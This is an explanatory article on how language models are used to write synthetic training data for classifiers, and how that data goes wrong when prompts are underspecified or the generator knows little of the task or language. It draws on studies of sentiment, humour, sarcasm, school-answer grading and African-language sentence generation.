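# How training data written by a language model goes wrong when the prompt is weak or the model knows little of the task

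## How a language model is used to write a training set

A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, usually learns from labelled examples. To build one that separates favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, an engineer collects several thousand reviews, pays people to mark each as positive or negative, and trains a model on the result. Since about 2019, researchers have also used language models to write the reviews. A pretrained language model has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word, so it can continue almost any opening line. Researchers choose the label first, then give the model an opening line (a prompt) that announces, for example, a positive film review, and the model writes something like one. By repeating this a hundred thousand times, they can build a training set that no person wrote or labelled.

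The generator is the model that writes the examples, and the student is the model, usually a much smaller one, that learns from them. Synthetic data are examples that a model wrote or labelled, while real data come from the world and are labelled by people.

### Why people do it, and how often

The labelled examples often do not exist. A chatbot for a new service has to recognise what kind of request each customer is making, but its developer may start with two, three or five sample sentences per kind of request, or with none (Anaby-Tavor, Carmeli and colleagues, *Do Not Have Enough Data?*, 2019).

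Even when people could label the data, the cost may be too high. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) reproduces a comparison for 3,000 sentences from film reviews. Human labelling cost $221 to $300 and took about 1,000 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, produced 3,000 examples in 46 minutes for $14.37. Those prices are old, and the accuracy figures are more useful. A classifier trained on the 3,000 human-labelled sentences reached 88% accuracy, while one trained on 6,000 examples from GPT-3 reached 76%.

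Privacy is another reason to generate training data. A hospital that cannot share its clinical notes might share invented ones that resemble them. However, a generator trained on real patient notes may repeat parts of them, because language models are good at memorising facts from their training text, which *Towards Zero-Label Language Learning* (2021) counts in their favour. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes synthetic data as free of any personally identifiable information, which is too strong as a general rule.

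By 2026, using language models to write training data was common. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, call synthetic data a key part of building datasets for every stage of training: pretraining, instruction tuning (teaching a model to follow written requests) and fine-tuning (further training for a particular task). The widely used pretraining corpus Nemotron-CC contains synthetic text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that write instructions, dialogues, reasoning traces and whole corpora for the next generation of models. According to *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), most of this work aims to improve performance on some task, and a stronger outside model often writes the data in a single round. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement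 of Large Language Models*, argue that model-written data now competes with human-curated data in quality, though whether it does must depend on the task.

### The procedure

*ZeroGen* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest version, which generates a dataset from prompts alone and then trains a small model on it. For film reviews, the method works as follows.

1. Draw a label y at random from the k labels of the task, each with probability 1/k. Here k is 2, and suppose the draw gives "positive".
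2. Put the label into a prompt T(y), a fixed sentence with a slot for the label. One of the ZeroGen prompts reads: The movie review in positive sentiment is: followed by an opening quotation mark.
3. Sample a text x from the generator. In symbols, x ~ P(· | T(y)), where P gives the probability of each possible continuation of the prompt. The generator adds a word at a time until it produces the closing quotation mark. The result might be "A deep and meaningful movie."
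4. Store the pair (x, y) and go back to the beginning.
5. Once there are enough pairs, train the student to predict y from x.

Step 3 needs some randomness, because a generator that always took the most probable next word would write the same positive review every time. Ye and colleagues therefore use methods such as nucleus sampling, which draws each word from the smallest group of candidates whose probabilities add up to a set total, such as 0.9. The generator's parameters, the numbers it learned in pretraining, stay fixed throughout.

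This works well on an easy task. Ye and colleagues used GPT2-XL, a generator with 1.5 billion parameters, to write 200,000 reviews, then trained DistilBERT, a student with 66 million parameters, on them. The student correctly classified the sentiment of 84.3% of real reviews from the film site IMDb. The generator scored 80.6% when asked directly, and the same student trained on 25,000 real reviews scored 87.2%. The student is also far cheaper to run than the generator. This matters commercially because, by an Amazon estimate they cite, using models rather than training them accounts for 90% of the infrastructure cost of machine learning in production.

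But nobody checks whether x fits y. In ordinary annotation, a person reads an existing text and then labels it. Here the label comes first, and the text only has to be a probable continuation of the prompt. If the generator responds to a request for a positive review with a hostile one, the hostile review enters the training set as positive. In the notation above, each pair has probability (1/k) · P(x | T(y)). The labels are right only to the extent that P(· | T(y)) gives high probability to texts that a human reader would also label y, and none of the five steps pushes it to do so.

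Engineers normally hold back some labelled data, the validation set, to choose between versions of a model. Ye and colleagues had no real labels to hold back, so they set aside a tenth of the synthetic data instead. This doesn't help catch the generator's mistakes, because a student that has learned them can score well on a validation set that contains the same mistakes.

### How the check disappeared

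Earlier methods included a check on the labels. Anaby-Tavor and colleagues started with a few real labelled sentences, sometimes only five per class. They used these to fine-tune the language model GPT-2 to write sentences for a given label, and to train a separate classifier. They generated ten times as many sentences as they needed, discarded those the classifier labelled differently, and kept the ones it classified with the most confidence. A classifier trained on five sentences per class is weak, but it provided a separate check on the label of every generated sentence.

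In *Generating Datasets with Pretrained Language Models*, Schick and Schütze (2021) used a language model to write pairs of sentences scored for similarity, without any real labels. They wrote three instructions, asking for a second sentence that means the same as the first, is somewhat similar to it, or is on a completely different topic. The instruction determined the pair's score. To keep the three kinds of pair distinct, they lowered the probability of any word that suited an instruction for greater similarity better than the one in use. They then read 100 of the resulting pairs themselves and found that only 47% of those that should have had the same meaning did. Asked to restate "A man is playing the cello", for example, the model wrote "The cello is playing the man". The sample is small, but it suggests that a label set by the instruction can fail to match the text.

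ZeroGen applied the label-free approach to sentiment, question answering and inference between sentences, with student models small enough to run almost anywhere. In the same month, February 2022, *Generating Training Data with Language Models* introduced SuperGen, a similar method that also trains a classifier separately from the generator. SuperGen generates many more texts than it keeps, so it reintroduced some selection, but without using real labels.

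### Variants

The ZeroGen prompt for film reviews contains only a description of the task. Such prompts are still in use. Lago and colleagues tried four prompts on models such as Qwen-3 and Gemma-3, the simplest of which gives basic instructions and the average length of a real example.

A prompt can also contain demonstrations, which are worked examples for the generator to imitate. For film reviews, these would be a few finished reviews with their labels, placed before the request for a new one so that the generator continues the series. Lago and colleagues take two from the human-written dataset and keep them fixed. Demonstrations tend to keep the output on task, but Nadăs and colleagues note that the generator may repeat the patterns of the few examples it is given.

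Another approach is to ground the text in a source document, so that the generator has less to invent. For question answering, ZeroGen takes a passage from an unlabelled corpus, uses a standard software tool to pick out a name or other entity as the answer, and has the generator write only the question. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) starts with web pages written by people and has a model write an instruction that each page could answer. The same model then selects the best candidates, so whether the instruction fits the page still depends on the model.

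Finally, a model can generate examples in rounds, starting from a small seed set written in advance. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Self-Instruct*, the best-known case. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each an instruction with one worked instance. To get each new batch of instructions, they showed GPT-3 eight from the pool, six written by people and two that the model had written earlier. They added a new instruction to the pool only if its wording did not overlap too closely with any already there. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for the new instructions. The final dataset had 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances. Others soon reused the method. According to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), Alpaca took both its queries and its answers from a stronger OpenAI model, Text-Davinci-003.

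A language model can also write the seed set. *ProGen* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2022), the successor to ZeroGen, uses examples from the first synthetic batch as demonstrations for the next.

### Four faults

*Self-Instruct* reports one author's review of 200 randomly chosen examples. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the output was an acceptable answer in 58%. All three parts were valid in 54%, so nearly half the examples had at least one fault. Wang and colleagues add that most of the faulty examples were still in the right format or partly correct. These figures are one person's judgement of a 2020 model's work.

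The most obvious fault is a wrong label. In *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning*, Gao, Pi and colleagues (2022) give examples from film reviews they generated using the ZeroGen method. A review that begins "One of the worst cult films ever made" is labeled positive, and one that credits a film with "a great job" of capturing what American troops went through in Afghanistan is labeled negative. When the task calls for an answer rather than a category, the equivalent fault is a wrong answer.

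A generated text may also be irrelevant to the task, because it is not a film review or expresses no clear opinion. Gao and colleagues found fewer irrelevant texts than wrong labels among the examples their method discarded. *UniGen* (2024) also describes mislabelled and irrelevant data as products of plain ZeroGen-style generation. The two faults can be hard to tell apart. One text that Gao and colleagues class as irrelevant is labelled negative and describes "a fresh and visceral portrait" of a man who wants to understand his own life. Many readers would call it a favourable review with the wrong label.

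Another fault is narrow range, where the examples are too much alike or leave out part of what the student will meet. This fault shows only in the set as a whole, since each example may be good on its own. Wang and colleagues found it when they had GPT-3 write the input before the label. For the task of detecting grammatical errors, GPT-3 wrote mostly grammatical sentences, so a student would have seen few errors to detect. For classification tasks, they switched to naming the label first, as in ZeroGen. This evens out the labels but relies on the text matching the label.

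The remaining fault is false content, meaning untrue statements about the world. How much it matters depends on the task. A generated review that names the wrong director does little harm to a student that only has to classify reviews as positive or negative. But a student trained on medical questions and answers learns the false statements themselves.

### Two conditions

In the expression P(· | T(y)), anything the generated text reflects of the task must come from either the prompt T or the generator P. A person writes the prompt, which has to convey what separates a right example from a wrong one. A prompt that fails to do this is called weak. The generator is a pretrained model, and its pretraining data must include enough relevant text for the prompt to draw on. A generator has thin coverage if that data contained little text on the task, in the domain or in the language. A weak prompt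 is much easier to fix in practice, because anyone can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, while more coverage requires another model, more training or outside material.

In the limitations section of the ProGen paper, Ye and colleagues warn that if a prompt cannot describe the task well, or if the generator has not seen enough related data in pretraining, the first batch may be so poor that the rounds built on it fail too. They did not test this. All five of their datasets consist of reviews of films, electronic products and restaurants, and the task is to sort them into positive and negative. A short sentence describes that task completely, and the web has many examples of it.

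*Towards Zero-Label Language Learning* credited the quality of its generated examples largely to what the model could retrieve from its pretraining, which suggests that examples will be worse when the model knows little of the task. Quality still depends on the task with newer models. The open models that Lago and colleagues tested in 2026 wrote well-formed examples for sentiment and emotion. But when asked for sentences with dependency trees, which record the word that each word attaches to, they often produced invalid trees that the researchers had to repair before training a student model on them.

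## When the prompt does not convey the task

Most tasks are harder to describe than sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt underspecified when it leaves out an essential requirement, so that contradictory outputs would all satisfy it. A generator can follow such a prompt exactly and still write examples that don't fit the intended task.

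### Tasks that resist description

People apply some criteria, such as those for humour, without being able to state them. When Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for humorous texts, their prompt listed irony, double meanings, parody and absurdity as marks of humour. Plenty of texts have one of these and are not funny. The task also called for texts without humour, which the prompt did not describe. Such texts are hard to describe because they share only a lack of humour. Bexte and Zesch (2025), in *Is Lunch Free Yet?*, meet the same difficulty with wrong answers to school questions. They cite the "Anna Karenina principle", named after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, which holds that correct answers are alike while an incorrect one can go wrong in any number of ways.

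Other gaps appear only in edge cases. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives the example of a programming exercise that asks for the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and words. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number of any kind every time, but the exercise's tests expected the largest whole number. Whoever wrote the description probably never noticed that it was ambiguous.

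Fine-grained labels create more of these boundaries, and each one needs its own explanation. A teacher who marks answers right or wrong has only one boundary to define, but there are several if the scheme also separates partly correct answers from irrelevant ones.

Sometimes people do not agree on the right answer. *My life is miserable, have to sign 500 autographs everyday* (2024) studies humblebrags, which are boasts disguised as complaints, and reports that people often struggle to label them consistently. The official label in such a dataset may be the one chosen by most of a small group of annotators, and it is hard to see how a prompt could describe the outcome of their vote.

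### How the generator fills the gap

Suppose that a prompt T(y) for the label y admits several readings, r. The probability that the generator writes a text x is then a weighted sum over the readings:

P(x | T(y)) = Σ P(r | T(y)) · P(x | r, y)

The weight P(r | T(y)) is the share of the output that follows reading r. If the weights are spread out, a large sample will contain examples of every reading, including the one the engineer had in mind. If one reading has nearly all the weight, nearly all of a hundred thousand examples will follow it, and generating more will not help.

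Richter and Papadakis measured how much the output varies in code generation, where a computer can check whether two programs do the same thing. They used MBPP, a set of 378 short Python exercises, with descriptions that other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. For each exercise, they sampled ten programs from each of three models and ran them on the same inputs. All ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the exercises, depending on the model and the type of rewriting, although varied readings of the descriptions should have produced programs that behave differently. The programs were identical and wrong on 23% to 55% of the exercises, compared with 10% to 16% for the original descriptions.

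Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, helps only a little. When Richter and Papadakis raised it from 0.2 to 1.0 for GPT-4.1-mini on the original exercises, the share of exercises with ten identical wrong programs fell from 15.1% to 10.3%. Drawing more samples is expensive, because an engineer needs about 300 identical samples in a row to be 95% confident that other behaviours make up less than 1% of a model's output (0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05). So someone who runs a prompt ten times and gets consistent results has learned little about whether the prompt is clear.

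These percentages do not carry over directly to training data, because a programming exercise has one intended behaviour and a training set ought to vary. Even when the generator follows the intended reading, the training set will also contain few borderline examples. A request for an ironic tweet makes obviously ironic tweets probable. A tweet that half its readers would take literally is unlikely to follow either that request or a request for a sincere tweet, so few such tweets will appear under either label. The student then has to learn the boundary between the labels from few examples near it.

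Generators do fill some gaps correctly. Yang and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products) and wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for a task. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as giving a weather warning that a traveller needs only on some trips. Boundary cases in a labelling task are conditional in the same way, so they are probably among the gaps that generators fill worst.

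How a model handles an unstated requirement can also change without notice. After updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, scores fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The same prompt may therefore produce a different dataset six months later.

Writing every requirement into the prompt works less well than one would hope. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. More recent models may handle long prompts better, but the result is a reason to focus the prompt on what the model gets wrong by default.

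### Rewording the prompt or enlarging the generator

A prompt can be weak even when the task is to write film reviews. In 2022, Ye and colleagues compared six wordings of a prompt for GPT2-XL by training the same student model, DistilBERT, on the output from each. The table shows each wording for the positive label and the student's accuracy on real reviews from IMDb and on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews.

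| Prompt | Texts used | IMDb | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Movie Review: | 10,000 | 60.88 | 67.43 |
| The positive movie review is | 100,000 | 77.44 | 77.06 |
| It was a review for a great movie: | 10,000 | 79.36 | 75.00 |
| The movie review in positive sentiment is: | 100,000 | 81.84 | 86.24 |
| Task: Write a review for a good movie. Review: | 100,000 | 83.40 | 78.90 |
| The movie review in positive sentiment for movie [title] is: | 100,000 | 83.40 | 86.35 |

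The best and worst wordings on IMDb differ by more than 22 points, even though the task is easy to understand. Two of the prompts were too weak to yield 100,000 distinct texts, so their scores come from training on 10,000. The smaller sets probably explain part of their lower scores, but not all, because on IMDb, 10,000 reviews of "a great movie" made a better training set than 100,000 continuations of "The positive movie review is". Repetition is itself a sign of a weak prompt, since a generator given little to work with tends to produce the same few texts. In the last row, the generator first made up a film title and then reviewed that film, which made the reviews more varied and raised the IMDb score by 1.6 points over the same wording without a title.

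No style of prompt worked best on every task. For film reviews, Ye and colleagues got their most reliable results from prompts written as complete sentences, and they suggest this is because pretraining text consists mostly of sentences. But the ranking reversed on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question. A terse, form-like prompt led to 70.55% accuracy, while two prompts in full sentences led to 53.71% and 55.65%, not far above guessing. Ye and colleagues could rank the prompts only because they had real labelled data to test on. Without labels, an engineer could not tell which prompt would lead to 61% accuracy and which to 83%.

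They also replaced GPT2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter generator, with OPT, an open model from Meta with 175 billion parameters, and kept the prompts and sampling method the same. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the share of answers the student got exactly right rose from 25.50% to 33.27%. On IMDb the student's accuracy fell from 84.28% to 79.99%, and on QNLI from 71.19% to 52.97%. Their explanation is that a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OPT, because they had picked the prompts with smaller models, and OPT might have done better with its own. Still, on IMDb and QNLI a hundredfold increase in size did not make up for a badly fitting prompt. It did help on SQuAD, the hardest of the three tasks and the one where extra knowledge is most useful.

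A stronger model can also be more uniform in its mistakes. On the ambiguous exercises of Richter and Papadakis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more on the first attempt than GPT-4.1-mini (44.0% against 36.4%), but its ten programs behaved identically on 60% of the exercises, compared with 50% for GPT-4.1-mini. A stronger model guesses better what the engineer meant, but when it guesses wrong, its output may vary even less, making the error harder to notice.

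### Ten tasks, from news topics to humour

Li and colleagues tested description-only prompts on ten classification tasks, chosen to range from objective to subjective. They ranked the tasks by showing 54 crowd workers pairs of tasks and asking which was more objective, meaning that clear features of the text determine the label without personal interpretation. For each task, GPT-3.5 wrote 3,000 texts per label, once from a description alone and once with a few real labelled texts in each prompt as demonstrations. The demonstrations were drawn from a tenth of the real training data.

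Li and colleagues trained the same student models on real and synthetic datasets of equal size and tested them on real texts. The table shows the results for BERT, a small language model often used as a classifier, and lists the tasks in rough order of subjectivity. The scores are macro-F1, which is out of 100 here and weights every class equally, however rare. The last column shows how much crowd workers agreed when labelling a sample of the real texts. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

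| Task | Real data | Description only | With demonstrations | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.51 |
| Relation between two entities | 98.6 | 92.4 | 96.4 | 0.43 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 87.6 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 0.19 |
| Spam text messages | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 | 0.27 |
| Emotion in Reddit comments | 93.7 | 72.7 | 81.9 | 0.30 |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 | 0.03 |
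| Emotion in tweets | 77.7 | 58.1 | 64.6 | 0.17 |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 | 0.01 |
| Sentiment of financial news | 83.2 | 48.2 | 70.6 | −0.03 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 | 0.06 |

Description-only data lowered the student's score by an average of 5.5 points on the first four tasks and 27.4 points on the other six. The student trained on description-only sarcasm data did about as well as random guessing.

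Demonstrations helped on nine of the ten tasks, making up three-quarters of the shortfall on humour but only a third on sarcasm. They were often more useful as training data than in a prompt. When Li and colleagues trained BERT directly on the pool of real examples, it scored 94.8 on humour and 76.1 on sarcasm, well above the student trained on texts generated with those examples. On film reviews and irony, training on the generated texts worked better.

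Changing the generator made little difference on the hard tasks. With description-only prompts, the humour score was 51.5 with GPT2-Large, 57.2 with Llama 2 and 56.0 with GPT-3.5. On spam, where the prompt was informative, the score rose from 86.4 with GPT2-Large to 93.8 with GPT-3.5.

Li and colleagues also found evidence that the synthetic data lacked borderline cases. They sampled 50 real test texts per class, had at least three crowd workers label each one, and measured how clear-cut each text was by the share of workers who chose the most common label. On eight of the ten tasks, students trained on description-only data became steadily more accurate as the test narrowed to clearer texts. Students trained on real data usually showed the same trend more weakly. This pattern would be expected if the synthetic sets contained mostly obvious examples. The generated texts were also closer in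 meaning to their nearest neighbours than real texts were, and this loss of variety was greater on the six subjective tasks.

### Is subjectivity the cause?

Li and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern. Subjective tasks may require more range and subtlety than language models can produce, and the official label on such tasks may be only a majority view, which a model cannot recover. Both explanations are plausible, but some of their results do not fit them.

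The crowd workers agreed on humour barely more often than they would by chance, yet the student trained on real data scored 97.0. No student could have predicted the labels that well if they were a matter of taste, so some regular difference must separate the two classes in the dataset, and the description failed to convey it. Irony in tweets is just as subjective, measured by worker agreement, but the student trained on tweets generated with demonstrations beat the one trained on real tweets by 9 points. Li and colleagues suggest that language models are good at creative writing with few formal rules. That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that they cannot handle subjective material.

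The sarcasm dataset counts every headline from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, as sarcastic and every headline from the news site HuffPost as not sarcastic. A student trained on real headlines can learn to tell the two publications apart by their subjects and style. The prompt mentioned neither publication, and the word "sarcastic" does not convey their subjects or style.

A worse defect was the prompt's opening instruction, which cast GPT-3.5 as a journalist writing sarcastic headlines even when the label required a headline without sarcasm. Similarly, the prompt for financial news specified "polar sentiments", although one of the three labels was neutral. The spam prompts were much better. Li and colleagues wrote a separate one for each label, noting that spam often imitates everyday conversation and that ordinary messages sometimes look like spam. Spam showed the smallest loss of all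 ten tasks, at 3.4 points. The tasks differ in too many other ways for this to prove much, but requesting sarcasm under both labels could produce a score near 50 even if the task's subjectivity had no effect.

Li and colleagues also suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge of politics and financial terms needed for the sarcasm and finance tasks, because the student did badly on them even with texts that people found easy to label. A bad prompt would have the same effect. Adding demonstrations raised the finance score from 48.2 to 70.6, which also suggests a problem with the prompt, because a few sentences teach a model little about finance but can show how the annotators used the word "neutral". The gain on sarcasm was smaller, perhaps because a handful of headlines does not show that the label depends on the publisher. A lack of knowledge may still have played some part, but the experiment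 had no condition that could separate the two causes.

So the useful question is whether a description of the task can convey the rule behind its labels. The task's subjectivity is a rough guide to the answer, but it fails for a task like the sarcasm dataset, whose rule is objective and would fit in one sentence but was missing from the prompt.

### Results with newer generators

*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems at first to contradict the failure on sarcasm. In a side test of this eleven-language study, Llama-3 70B wrote 100 English texts per class for sarcasm detection, and a student model, XLM-RoBERTa, was trained on them. The student scored 12 points higher in F1 than Llama-3 did when classifying the same test texts.

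However, the improvement is over the generator's own performance as a classifier. Human-labelled examples still gave a better student, by up to 4 points. The prompt also included ten human-written examples and an explanation of each label, which a language model had written after seeing human examples. There is some doubt about the task as well, since the dataset that Pecher and colleagues cite comes from a competition whose title refers to humour and offence. The result does support the claim that a newer generator, given real examples and a description based on them, can produce training data nearly as good as a small human-labelled set on a task of this kind. It does not show how well the same generator would do from a description alone.

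A generator can write useful examples for a task it performs badly. Li, Bonatti and colleagues (2024) found this with GPT-3.5 in *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification*. GPT-3.5 scored 0.300 in F1 at identifying the emotion in tweets, while student models trained on its generated tweets averaged 0.404. On film reviews, it scored 0.956 and the student models scored 0.845. Writing a text for a given label is a different skill from recognising a text's label, so a high score on a task does not guarantee that a model will generate good data for it.

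The Microsoft team's results also support using demonstrations. Description-only prompts gave the least varied data, and demonstrations helped most with emotion in tweets and star ratings of Amazon products, which the team suspects were its most subjective tasks. But demonstrations caused a problem on BoolQ, a task of answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. With demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-3.5 wrote some questions whose answer was "no" by simply inserting a word such as "only", as in "Did the Mars Exploration Rover mission only involve one rover?" Such words appeared in 131 of 1,000 questions with one demonstration, against 11 with none. A student trained on these questions can learn to look for the word and ignore the passage. When Li, Bonatti and colleagues had the model rephrase the one-demonstration questions as people would type them into a search engine, the student's F1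 rose from 0.38 to 0.74.

Work with newer generators finds that the gap persists on subjective material. In *So let's replace this phrase with insult*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) used Llama 3 and Qwen models to write toxic versions of neutral sentences, as training data for models that make toxic text polite. The resulting models performed up to 30% worse than models trained on human-written data. A weak prompt may not be the only reason, because developers train these generators to avoid insults, and the researchers had to alter the generators' internal activations to get toxic text. The generated humblebrags in *My life is miserable, have to sign 500 autographs everyday* were also well written but lacked the swearing and stretched words ("sooooo") of real ones. The generator spelled words normally because a definition of humblebragging does not mention spelling.

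*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, reports more favourable results in a field that also has many disputed cases. It describes classifiers that match human-annotated baselines after training on consensus labels from several language models. But those models label texts rather than write them. If the texts come from real users, they already include borderline cases, swearing and odd spelling, so the prompt has less to convey.

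### Student answers on a five-way scale

Bexte and Zesch wanted to train automatic graders for 84 school science questions without first collecting answers from students. The graders had to label each answer as correct, partially correct, contradictory (it contradicts the correct answer), irrelevant (it concerns the subject but does not answer the question) or non-domain (it has nothing to do with the subject, like "I don't know"). DeepSeek-v2, a small open model with 15.7 billion parameters, wrote 100 answers per label for each question. Each prompt contained the question and a definition of the label, except for "correct", which was not defined.

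Graders trained on the generated answers did poorly, and more data did not help. The best type of grader scored a macro-F1 of 0.55 when trained on real student answers and 0.28 when trained on the same number of generated ones. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 0.21.

To find out why, Bexte, Zesch and an assistant graded 750 of the generated answers by hand, without seeing the labels given to the model. For each label, the table shows how many of the 150 answers requested across three questions fit that label.

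| Label requested | Answers that fitted, of 150 |
|---|---|
| Correct | 57 |
| Partially correct | 49 |
| Contradictory | 58 |
| Irrelevant | 119 |
| Non-domain | 109 |

The two labels that require no judgement about the quality of an answer did best. The generating model barely distinguished correct answers from partially correct ones. For the question "How do you define a controlled experiment?", 50 requests for correct answers produced 23 correct and 26 partially correct ones, while 50 requests for partially correct answers produced 26 correct and 18 partially correct ones. These labels therefore give a student model almost no information about which of the two grades an answer deserves.

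The prompt is a likely cause. It defined a partially correct answer as one with only some of the information in the reference answer, but it did not include the reference answer. The generator had to work out for itself what a complete answer contained and how much the teachers expected.

Some of the errors have other causes. On a question about how lengthening a plucked string changes its pitch, 14 of the 50 supposedly correct answers contradicted the right one, which looks more like a gap in the model's knowledge of physics than a fault in the prompt. The human graders agreed with one another less on the generated answers than on real ones, so their counts are not exact. Bexte and Zesch used one small model and one prompt. They asked for ten answers at a time, which may have led the model to vary answers that should have stayed much the same.

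The generated texts were usable once their labels were corrected. On the three questions graded by hand, the best type of student scored 0.06 when trained on 250 generated answers with their original labels, and 0.58 when trained on the same answers with hand-corrected labels. A student trained on the 40 or so real answers available for each question scored 0.50.

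## When the model has seen little of the task

In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a short, simple sentence in Kanuri, which about 9.6 million people in west and central Africa speak as their first language. The request left little room for misreading, but GPT-4o wrote good Hausa, a larger language of the same region.

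The formula for a prompt with several readings also describes this failure, although here the prompt is clear. Let l stand for each language in which the generator might respond:

P(x | T) = Σ P(l | T) · P(x | l)

If the prompt T specifies Kanuri, P(Kanuri | T) should be close to 1. But if the pretraining text contained little Kanuri, this weight can be small, and the output drifts into a neighbouring language that the generator has seen far more of. The other factor, P(x | Kanuri), is the generator's estimate of what Kanuri text looks like. This estimate can also be wrong when the generator has seen little Kanuri, and may favour words that do not exist or a few stock sentences. Rewording the prompt can raise the weight on Kanuri, but it does little to improve a poor estimate of Kanuri text.

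DeRenzi and colleagues saw all of these faults. Their lead Kanuri reviewer found that GPT-4.5 wrote mostly Kanuri but often switched into Hausa. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote mostly Kanuri, with occasional words that the reviewer could not place in either language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeated itself in Chichewa, a language of southern Africa. Only 37% of the 700,000 Chichewa sentences it wrote were distinct, compared with 86% of the 530,400 from a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers ran no comparison in English, so some of the repetition may come from asking for hundreds of thousands of short sentences.

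### Why the text stays fluent

A generator writes a text one word at a time, so the probability of the whole text w₁ … wₙ is a product:

P(w₁ … wₙ | T) = Π P(wᵢ | T, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

The probability of each word depends on the words already written as well as on the prompt. Once a sentence has begun in Hausa, the most probable next word is another Hausa word. The finished sentence is well formed, and no later step compares it with the request.

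Fluency also draws on much more text than knowledge does. A generator can learn how a medical case report reads from reports on every disease, but it learns the signs of a rare disease only from text about that disease. If there is little such text, the generator can still write a convincing report that lists the wrong signs.

*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines where generation in poorly covered languages breaks down inside two models, Llama 3.1 and Aya-23, each with 8 billion parameters. The models translated single words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one produces a word. The researchers used the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show what word the model would produce if it stopped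 there.

The middle layers often had the correct answer, but in a language other than the one requested. English made up 48.5% of the correct intermediate answers in Llama 3.1 and 30.7% in Aya-23, and most of the rest were in other well-covered languages. The last few layers then switched to the requested language, which usually worked for French or Indonesian. For Marathi, which neither model officially supports, the correct answer disappeared and no correct Marathi word replaced it.

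Bafna and colleagues measured how often this happened by calculating the share of a model's wrong final answers for which some earlier layer had the right meaning. The share was above one half for 65% of language pairs in Aya-23 and 78% in Llama 3.1. The test is generous because it counted an answer as correct if it appeared at any earlier layer in any language except the source language. It also used single words, which are much easier than whole reviews or dialogues. Still, the result suggests that a generator may know enough about a task and lack only the ability to express it in a particular language. The failure came earlier when the model had to read the poorly covered language. Aya-23 often failed to understand Telugu words at all, even when it had to answer in French.

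### Ten African languages

Languages offer the best evidence on thin coverage because researchers can roughly rank them by how much text exists. DeRenzi and colleagues wanted sentences in ten African languages that a speech synthesiser could read aloud to make training data for speech recognition. Their prompt asked for sentences of 5 to 15 words on 34 themes, with English translations.

For each language, native-speaking linguists rated 1,200 sentences from several models. They scored readability and naturalness from 1 to 7, and marked whether the grammar was correct and whether every word was real. They also checked the English translation to see whether the model's sentence meant what it was supposed to. The researchers considered an average readability above 5 good enough for their purpose.

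At least one model passed that mark in eight of the ten languages, but every model averaged below 4 in Kanuri and Kinande. Both belong to the lowest category in a common ranking of languages by available data. The number of speakers was a poor guide, since Kinande has about 10 million by the study's estimate, while Dholuo, where at least one model passed, has 5 million. The data ranking is also an imperfect guide, because the researchers would place Dholuo, which it omits, in one of its two lowest categories.

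The best model also varied by language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 in eight of the ten languages, but DeRenzi and colleagues say nobody can know in advance which model will do best in a given language.

They then tried to improve GPT-4o by fine-tuning it to translate from English. Plain GPT-4o wrote sentences with English translations, and the fine-tuned version translated the English back into the target language. For Hausa, average readability barely changed, at 6.00 with fine-tuning and 5.98 without, but a score near 6 left little room to improve. For Kanuri, fine-tuning on 5,000 sentence pairs lowered the average from 1.55 to 1.18. This was one attempt with default settings, so it does not rule out fine-tuning for such languages, but a few thousand sentence pairs may be too few to teach a language the model can barely write.

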